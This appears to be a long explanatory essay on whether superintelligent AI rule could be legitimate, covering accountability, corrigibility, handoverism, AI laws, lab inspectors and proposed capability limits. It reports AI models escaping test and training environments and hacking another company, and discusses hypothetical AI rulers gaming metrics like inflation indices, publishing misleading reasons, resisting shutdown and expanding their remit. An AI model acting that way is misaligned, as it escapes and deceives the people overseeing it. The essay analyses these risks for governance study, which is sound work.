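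## Political theory: can citizens consent to decisions they cannot follow?

Citizens already live under decisions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people know why their water company adds a particular dose of chlorine, or why the central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point rather than a half. They accept such decisions partly because someone outside the organisation could examine them and object if they were wrong. If AI systems became far more capable than humans, there might be no one who could do that.

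In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher described an early form of this problem. Algocracy is government in which computer programs make or heavily influence official decisions. Danaher argued that good results don't make such decisions legitimate unless citizens can also take part in them and understand them. People could resist by keeping programs out of some decisions, though they would lose the programs' benefits, or they could adapt, perhaps by enhancing their own minds. He doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value in public life.

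In April, Tony Rost (2026) argued more generally in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Nobody had needed to state this assumption, because it had always been true. A medieval king knew far more about foreign affairs than a farmer, but the farmer could have followed the king's reasons if someone had explained them.

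### What gives anyone the right to rule?

The American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept, and that those in power must justify their use of it with reasons every citizen can assess. If a minister banned Sunday trading because of a dream, other citizens would have no way to assess her reason. They would be in much the same position if a superintelligence had an excellent argument for its decision that nobody else could follow.

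David Estlund, another American philosopher, argues that expertise doesn't confer a right to rule. Even if a doctor knows that a patient's drinking will kill him, she has no right to pour away his whisky. Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people should be in charge because they know better. Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's.

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of unchecked power over a person. A slave whose kind master never whips him is still unfree because the master could do so at any time. By this standard, a superintelligence that could override everyone would dominate people even if it never harmed them. They would be free only if they could effectively challenge and control it.

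The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority offers the most promising defence of AI rule. In his view, an authority is legitimate if people who obey it do better at what they already have reason to do than they would by relying on their own judgement. A ship's captain can follow a harbour pilot without knowing where the sandbanks are, as long as she knows that ships with pilots reach the dock more often than ships without them. But she must be able to judge the pilot's record for herself.

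### Central banks

Democracies have handed considerable power to unelected experts, and central banks are the clearest case. Politicians facing an election have a reason to lower interest rates, which helps the economy for a while and raises prices later. Many countries therefore let an independent central bank set the rates.

The British government sets the Bank of England a 2% inflation target. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, and shoppers could tell from prices that something had gone wrong. The governor had to explain the miss in a public letter, and members of parliament questioned him. Outside economists with the same training as his staff argued about whether the bank had raised rates too late. Parliament could have changed the bank's powers, and the government could choose a different governor when his term ended.

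Rost divides this kind of accountability into three parts: transparency, having to answer questions, and facing penalties. One part can make up for weakness in another. For example, if a central bank publishes vague minutes, its governor still has to answer questions from a committee with its own economists.

Now suppose a superintelligence runs the bank, with the wider task of making the country as prosperous as possible over 30 years. In its fourth year, unemployment rises to 9%. The system says its policy prevented a banking collapse that would have pushed unemployment to 15%. It publishes all its reasoning, which fills ten million pages, but no outside economist is capable enough to judge whether the collapse would have happened. The committee can question the system but might find a false answer just as convincing as a true one, and Parliament can replace it only with another system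 that nobody can judge.

Legal penalties may be no more useful. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers proposals to make AI systems legally responsible for the harm they do. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, but making the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. He prefers to keep people and companies responsible. A court could then fine someone, but it would still need to know whether the system had made a mistake.

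Oversight is easier to preserve if the task is narrow. If the superintelligence only had to keep inflation near 2%, independent statisticians could still record prices, and parliament could compare the result with the target. The central bank example therefore supports giving AI limited tasks with visible results much more than it supports letting AI decide what would make a country prosper.

### Six tests for an AI ruler

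Rost applies six tests to an imaginary arrangement that is deliberately favourable to AI. A superintelligence has binding authority over one limited field, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers. They can suspend or end the AI's role, and must renew it at regular intervals. The system sincerely tries to do its job.

He calls the capability gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for these safeguards to work. In that case, the arrangement fails four of the tests for reasons that any version of it would share:

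| Test | What it requires | Result under a radical capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions that bind them | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the ruler does, demand reasons and impose penalties | In doubt, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the ruler or shut it down | In doubt, but technical progress might help |
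| Non-domination | Citizens can challenge and control the ruler's power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The ruler decides only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the ruler breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

In the past, corrigibility has depended on rulers having to live among people who could punish them, as the Roman dictatorship shows. In an emergency the Senate could have a dictator appointed with full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The people he had commanded could have punished him for staying on.

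A superintelligence might accept correction because it wanted to, but that would require engineers to have solved the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this in a system that capable. It might be too weak to resist, but that contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the system would work out for itself that it governs better if people trust it.

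Subsidiarity fails because a superintelligence would do almost everything better than a local council or a national parliament, so there would always be a case for giving it more tasks. A parliament might lawfully assign it new ones one by one. In a pandemic, the system might act first and get approval afterwards. Its remit might also have no clear limits, since a system in charge of flood defences would soon have reasons to intervene in housing and farming.

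Existing limits of this kind are often weak. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law should be left to them. If they gather a third of the votes within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it can still go ahead. Twelve parliaments did this in 2012 over a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked support among governments. Rost thinks that exact limits and independent judges could do better.

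Relying on a single system undermines resilience because it creates a single point of failure. Using several systems would fix this, but he thinks no institutional design can fix the remaining problems of legitimacy and non-domination.

Rost's case on legitimacy is the weaker of the two. It depends on the system's reasoning being incomprehensible, and he accepts that better tools could solve the problem if the reasoning were merely opaque. He also doesn't clearly separate how a ruler reaches a decision from how it defends the decision. A judge may reach a verdict partly by instinct, but the court publishes reasons, and an appeal court reviews those. A superintelligence could likewise find a policy by a process nobody understands and then defend it with an argument that everybody can assess. Rost replies that a system that had to reason only in human terms would lose its advantage, but it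 would lose only part of it, because many good ideas are much easier to assess than to find. A greater danger is that the published argument might not reflect the system's actual reasons.

The argument from non-domination applies even to a superintelligence that people can understand. If it controlled the army and the power grid, people might understand all of its plans and still be unable to stop it. Governments normally deal with an institution that has become too powerful by changing its rules or replacing its officials. Neither would help if the danger came from the gap in capability between the superintelligence and people.

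The tests come largely from democratic theory, so a sceptic could object that any AI ruler is bound to fail them. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results. Central banks, for instance, do well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. The tests can therefore distinguish between institutions, but persuading someone who thinks good government doesn't have to be democratic would take a separate argument about outcomes.

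### Checks that fail together

Constitutions rely on several checks because each is imperfect. If a parliamentary committee, a court and a free press each miss 20% of a government's abuses, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of abuses escape all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or eight in 1,000.

Rost argues that a radical capability gap would remove this protection. Citizens assess a ruler's reasons, committees evaluate its performance, and opponents challenge its decisions, all of which require the ability to judge what the ruler is doing. If that ability is missing, the checks fail in the same cases. In the example, the committee, court and press would all miss the same 20% of abuses, so 200 out of 1,000 would go unnoticed.

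Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If half of each institution's misses come from an inability that all three share, together they miss about 10% of abuses. Even 20 institutions with the same weakness would still miss that 10%. It would be better to add one check that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system's plans, such as a physical limit on what the system can control.

### If the results are good

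Rost regards good results as the strongest argument for AI rule. If a superintelligence made people healthier, safer and richer than any elected government had, they might reasonably obey it, as Raz's theory allows. His answer is a regress:

1. Good results can justify a ruler only if someone independent can confirm that they are good.
2. To do that, people need measures, such as incomes or exam results, that reflect what they care about.
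3. To know whether the measures still reflect it, people need to understand how the ruler's actions affect them. That takes the ability that they lack.

Statisticians calculate inflation, for example, from the prices of several hundred goods and services. A superintelligence judged by this measure might find ways to hold down those prices while everything else became more expensive. A human banker could try the same thing, but other economists would probably notice.

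The regress does end, though. People don't need a statistical index to know that they are hungry, that soldiers have taken their neighbour away, or that their child has died. Citizens could therefore detect a disastrous ruler even if it was far cleverer than they were, provided that the disaster was visible and left them time to act.

Citizens would find it much harder to recognise a ruler that was only fairly good. If incomes rose by 3% a year, nobody could tell whether a better policy would have raised them by 6%, or whether the system was keeping the difference for its own purposes. Citizens would also have trouble recognising harms that took 40 years to appear. And a system that could shape what people wanted might make them satisfied with whatever it gave them.

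Results can therefore justify some AI authority, but less of it as the task gets broader. Rost similarly suggests limiting an AI ruler to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

### AI advisers for citizens

Citizens might use AI themselves to help them follow decisions they otherwise could not. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters, many about AI that helps people deliberate instead of deciding for them. One chapter describes an assistant that checks facts, summarises comments and points out contradictions in a debate. Another considers tools that put official language into plain words and help people turn their own experience into an argument others will recognise.

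AI assistants could make decisions much less opaque. A tenant who can't read a 900-page planning document could ask an assistant whether it affects her street, and then look up the page the assistant cites.

The regress returns when the assistant has to assess a superintelligent ruler. A weak assistant couldn't follow the ruler's reasoning, and the tenant could judge a strong one only by its results. She would then be trusting the assistant instead of the ruler. That may still be an improvement, since she can choose her assistant and compare it with her neighbours', and it cannot command her. The improvement would be much smaller if a few companies supplied everyone's assistants, especially if one of those companies had also built the ruler.

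An adviser helps a citizen most when it points her to a claim she can check herself, such as "this policy closes your clinic in March," rather than an overall judgment such as "this policy is unwise on balance."

### Several AI systems checking one another

Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need several AI systems with different aims, so that if one broke down or tried to exceed its powers, the others could step in. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also wants to use AI to monitor and control AI, so that well-behaved systems stay ahead of badly behaved ones and people stay in charge. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak's plan needs a limit on how fast AI advances, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

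Having rival systems oversee one another avoids part of the regress, because the overseers would have the ability that people lack. But when two systems disagree about whether a third has broken the rules, someone has to decide which to believe. If people decide, they need to be able to judge the dispute. If the systems vote, people have to trust the majority, and systems trained in similar ways on similar text may share the same mistakes, which would make their majority less reliable.

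Limits on rulers' power are also not enough to meet Pettit's standard. When English barons made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215, they put real limits on his power, but most peasants remained unfree because the barons were protecting themselves. AI systems might similarly keep one another in check without giving people any control over them. Having several rulers is safer than having one, but citizens govern themselves only if they can direct or dismiss their rulers.

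### Limiting AI to advice

Perhaps AI should only recommend, and people should always decide. The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this rule to sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but not to let the program determine the sentence. The court also required that judges receive a warning about the program's limitations. COMPAS was opaque only because its developer kept its workings secret as a trade secret.

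The judges lost little by disagreeing with COMPAS, because later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew only a few facts about each case. Advice from a much more accurate system would be harder to reject. Suppose a minister has to choose between two options in each of many cases. An AI system picks the better option 95% of the time, and she would do so 70% of the time on her own. If their mistakes are unrelated, she is right in only about 11% of the cases where they disagree. Unless she can tell which cases those are, she does best by always following the advice, so the system is in effect making the decisions she signs.

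A right of refusal would still have some value, because a minister could reject a plan for its aims without disputing the forecast. She might accept that closing small hospitals would save 200 lives a year and still decide that villages should keep theirs. Having AI predict the consequences and people choose between them avoids the regress better than the other proposals do. Its weakness is that somebody has to draw up the options, and a system that shows her three of 1,000 possible plans has already made most of the choice.

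### Self-government or welfare

Some people who work on AI would go further and let a benevolent superintelligence take control, a view critics call "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how the essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes it from the belief that machines ought to replace humanity. Supporters of a handover still put human interests first, but they think well-aligned AI might serve those interests better than people would if it were in charge, which Alexander finds plausible.

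In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) argues that even handing control to a benevolent AI would end self-government. People would live in comfort in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she adds that a permanent handover could take the choice away from later generations.

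Teslo thinks the idea is common. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies hold some version of it, but this is a rough guess, since she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, writes that the public strongly dislikes the idea. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, cites a poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as AI's well-kept pets, though the word "pets" may have influenced some respondents.

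The opposing view is that welfare matters more than control. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Amodei and others argue that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational, and perhaps unethical, to keep it from taking control. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less if the cars prove safer. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse, and he has since rejected the idea that he supports a handover.

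Voters together can remove a bad government, which protects their welfare as well as their dignity. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy. An ordinary citizen who traded self-government for a longer and healthier life would give up very little personal influence, because one vote almost never changes the result of an election with 30 million voters. But if all citizens made this trade, they would lose the protection they have together. A benevolent AI would make that protection unnecessary, but people would have to be certain of its benevolence before giving the protection up.

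The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, while Teslo's complaint is that people would no longer choose the destination. Most of the benefits that supporters of a handover describe would come from the work AI does, and people can use that work without giving AI political power. For example, a hospital can use a drug designed by an AI system that has no say in who becomes health minister.

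Mowshowitz doubts that this arrangement would last. He dislikes the idea of a handover, but thinks the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to survive. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence at all.

If he is right, people who care only about welfare have to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of a mistake. About 60 million people die each year. If AI rule would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But if there is a 1% chance that people have misjudged the AI and that it would kill everyone, the expected loss is about 80 million lives, roughly the same as from 13 years of delay. So even someone who placed no value on self-government might want to wait more than a decade if that would remove the risk.

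## The record of governments, companies and the public so far

A long wait would require someone to make every serious developer wait, and no government had done so by December 2026. But legislators had proposed bans, and the leading companies had accepted a few short delays.

### How far AI moves while a parliament writes a law

Suppose a government proposes a law today and it comes into force 36 months later. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in between, from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would still reach almost six months of work. The fast pace may not last, and METR could hardly time people on tasks that take 14 years. But even at the older pace, the legislators would be writing rules for systems very unlike any they could examine.

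Thirty-six months is not a pessimistic guess for how long an AI law takes to come into force, since the EU's AI Act took 39. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on such models, 19 months later. Legislators had to add rules for these models while negotiating the rest of the law. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models began in August 2025.

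California moved faster. Its law on the most advanced models, SB 53, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It came into force on 1 January 2026, about 12 months after it was introduced, or about 23 months counting from February 2024, when the same state senator introduced a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

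| Law | Months taken | Rise in AI's time horizon over that many months, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its introduction | 12 | 10 times |
| SB 53, counting from the vetoed bill | 23 | About 80 times |
| EU AI Act, until it came into force | 39 | About 1,800 times |
| EU AI Act, until the duties on general-purpose models began | 51 | About 18,000 times |

A law that is slow to pass can still be useful. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, applies to whatever model causes them, though a ban on one named ability may soon be out of date. Regulators who already have powers can also act quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and let it return within weeks, after OpenAI changed how it informed users about their data.

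Parliaments could keep up with technology better by giving a regulator broad powers in advance. But they would face the Collingridge dilemma, because they would have to choose those powers before they knew the harms. They would also be moving decisions from elected politicians to officials whom voters can't dismiss.

### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In one of them, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more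 excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, and only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The institute has an obvious interest in such a result, but AP-NORC's later findings make it easier to believe.

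These polls are better evidence of unease than of support for a particular law. A respondent can say that AI is moving too fast without considering the drawbacks of slowing it down. She might answer differently if a slower pace meant waiting longer for a cancer drug, or if she thought China would carry on regardless.

A citizens' assembly can put such trade-offs to people. Its organisers choose members by lot, let them question experts and ask them to agree on recommendations. Ireland's assembly on abortion first met in October 2016. It recommended a change to the constitution, voters approved one in a referendum, and a new law took effect in January 2019. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, with 60 members who met over three weekends. The panel discussed AI in general rather than superintelligence, and EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December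 2023. If an assembly on superintelligence took as long to produce a law as Ireland's did, its lateness would be a bigger problem than the Belgian panel's.

Public opinion may have helped to stop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. But state governors and attorneys general also fought the ban, and they have much more influence over senators than a poll does. There is little sign that public opinion has produced new federal rules. In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had done little to rein in the industry and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

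Accidents seem to have moved people in the industry more. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) says the fallout from that attack was one reason the debates at an October conference of executives, officials and nonprofit leaders felt much more urgent than in earlier years. Limits on how intelligent a model may be were a main topic.

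### Bills, an accord and two summits

The most drastic American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Cappelletti, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

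The bill would also be hard to apply. One part of its definition covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". AI already exceeds people in chess and some mathematics but not in everything, so a court would have to decide how many abilities are enough. The other part covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but it would be unsafe to test for that ability by letting a system attempt it.

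*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties. Since AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies, such a law would need to say how much human involvement is enough. California's SB 53 is milder and requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place. In Britain, members of the House of Lords have debated a moratorium on superintelligence, but the debate doesn't commit ministers to act.

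The White House has preferred voluntary measures to binding rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government evaluate products before a wide release, ABC News reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In September he and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

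The accord gave critics a standard to hold companies to, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. It also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence. Public opinion may therefore have influenced companies' promises, though not the law.

A limit in one country would do little if developers elsewhere ignored it, so talks between the United States and China matter more than most domestic bills. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In December the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted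 China's account, which was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The incident channel is the most useful of these results because it gives officials a specific action to take. If a runaway model attacked a Chinese bank from an American data centre, a quick message might stop Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't slow anyone's AI development.

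The same month, Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, and a government might publish the same warning to get its rivals to slow down. Still, it is some evidence that Chinese leaders would not ignore the danger. China's economic planning agency also promised in November to speed up AI legislation.

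### Inspectors inside the companies

Outsiders gained much more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

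METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows what this access can achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Its staff called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

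If AI models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, there is less reason for reassurance with each more capable model. A review that takes three months could be out of date by the time it is published.

The review also shows why redactions matter. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR's staff thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving the examples out, since details of a weakness in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But the public has to trust METR's word that the missing examples were evidence of weaker monitoring.

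Unlike METR, bank examiners work for government agencies that can fine a bank or order it to change. METR can publish a worrying report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it and could end the arrangement. These agreements improve oversight of the companies but don't give citizens any more democratic control over them.

### Altman's limit

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," and added that he had been waiting for it all his life, according to ABC News. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on another podcast in December he said people were "on the eve of the singularity". He evidently uses the word loosely, because in December he described the singularity as still to come after saying in July that it had begun, so neither remark is much use as evidence of how far AI has advanced.

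Tom Sanders's Newsweek article *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) quotes Altman as wanting a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to ensure that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well, but he didn't want a "forever limit" because he expects people to become smarter too.

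A limit that achieved what Altman wants would, by definition, prevent a singularity. He came to favor a limit reluctantly, describing himself as a natural "tech accelerationist".

A week earlier, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that AI should not get too far ahead of people. They argued that even if a superintelligence had exactly the right goals, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is close to Rost's argument about domination, and is surprising from a company whose business is making AI more capable.

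It is less clear who would set the limit. According to Sanders's account of the podcast, governments would set it, while Stanciuc reports that Altman asked AI companies to agree on one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the essay leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed people. Similarly, Altman, Brockman and their former colleague Ilya Sutskever had earlier held that the limits on such systems should be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. No country has a procedure for making that decision.

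### What to measure

OpenAI wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and says models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. A large gain in ability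 may therefore correspond to a change in loss of less than 0.1, and small differences in how companies measure loss could decide which of them has crossed a limit.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 150 fragments and the other into 180, their losses per fragment are 0.80 and 0.67. The second model would seem to be past Pachocki's danger zone and the first far from it. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem.

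Comparing different companies' scores is a second, harder problem. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code because a model might have memorised a public test. Other companies also use their own code, and some code is easier to predict, so Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that the companies' scores can't be compared. An independent inspector could give every model the same secret test, but would need access to all of them.

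Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that loss doesn't depend at all on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

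Perplexity also doesn't show how AI's overall abilities compare with people's. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next fragment of text. By that measure AI passed people years ago, when its work was still easy to follow. A limit meant to preserve understanding would have to be based on a direct test of understanding, such as how often overseers correctly predict what a model will do in new cases.

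OpenAI partly recognises this. According to Constantin, its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Since leading models already do more of their reasoning where people can't see it, a strict version of that threshold might apply very soon. The essay doesn't say where the first threshold should be.

### Who would check, and who would punish

Constantin points out that the essay also doesn't say who would check that companies obeyed or what would happen to one that didn't. A company that reported its own score would have an incentive to choose a favourable test. The assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the checking, but both companies let them in voluntarily, and a less careful competitor could refuse.

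Inspectors would have to look for hidden work too. A very large data centre is hard to conceal because it uses as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can't tell from the power bill whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need records from inside. Their task would get harder as better methods let developers train the same model with fewer chips.

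Rules on AI are harder to enforce across borders. An American court can fine an American company, but nobody can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without China's consent, and the United States would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes using the American lead in AI instead. It still rejects a pause, but it supports cooperation with China on safety, continued controls on chip exports, and a law that limits the speed of recursive self-improvement.

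The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Parekh. If American companies were six months ahead of a competitor that didn't wait, two 90-day waits would use up the lead. Amodei's plan can therefore gain some time, but gaining a decade would require an agreement with China.

### Does competition defeat every ban?

Vinge thought no agreement to prevent a singularity would hold. He argued that a singularity will happen if it can, even if every government is "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

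Vinge's argument depends on how much a cheat can gain and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a country that secretly breaks a ban gains 10 units if it succeeds and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Cheating is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of being caught is below 25%. If success brings 1,000 units instead, cheating is worthwhile unless that chance is above 97%. Vinge had the larger kind of prize in mind, while past bans have involved smaller ones.

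| Technology | Restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A treaty of 1972, without inspectors | The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Nuclear weapons | A treaty of 1968, with inspectors | Nine countries have them; President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Cloned babies | Bans in many countries | No confirmed case |
| Gene-edited babies | National rules and scientific norms | A Chinese scientist broke them in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison |

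The Soviet case fits Vinge's argument that a ban only hands the technology to someone else. The other cases count against it. Nuclear weapons are the most relevant, because they bring a great military advantage and most countries still don't have them. Inspectors helped limit their spread, as did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. But the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty still have them, and a limit on AI would have to restrain those already in the lead.

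AI companies have also withheld or delayed models at some cost to themselves. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model because of the danger to cybersecurity, though by June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers, according to ABC News. OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a training environment, according to Constantin. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on improving later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports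 that this wait could get longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, less than one doubling of AI's time horizon, and even six waits of 90 days would add only about a year and a half. The promise also doesn't stop Anthropic from using its previous model during each wait.

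Still, these delays are evidence against the strongest form of Vinge's claim, that competitors never give up an advantage. They are also what his argument would lead us to expect from restraint without enforcement, since each was short and each company chose its own terms. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

Vinge also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence first gets to use it. A government that expected to lose control of the machine would have no reason to race to build it or to cheat on a ban. Qiushi's essay and Altman's proposal both suggest that the fear of losing control is spreading among influential people in the two leading countries. This fear would make a ban much easier to keep, provided each side could tell that the other really shared it.
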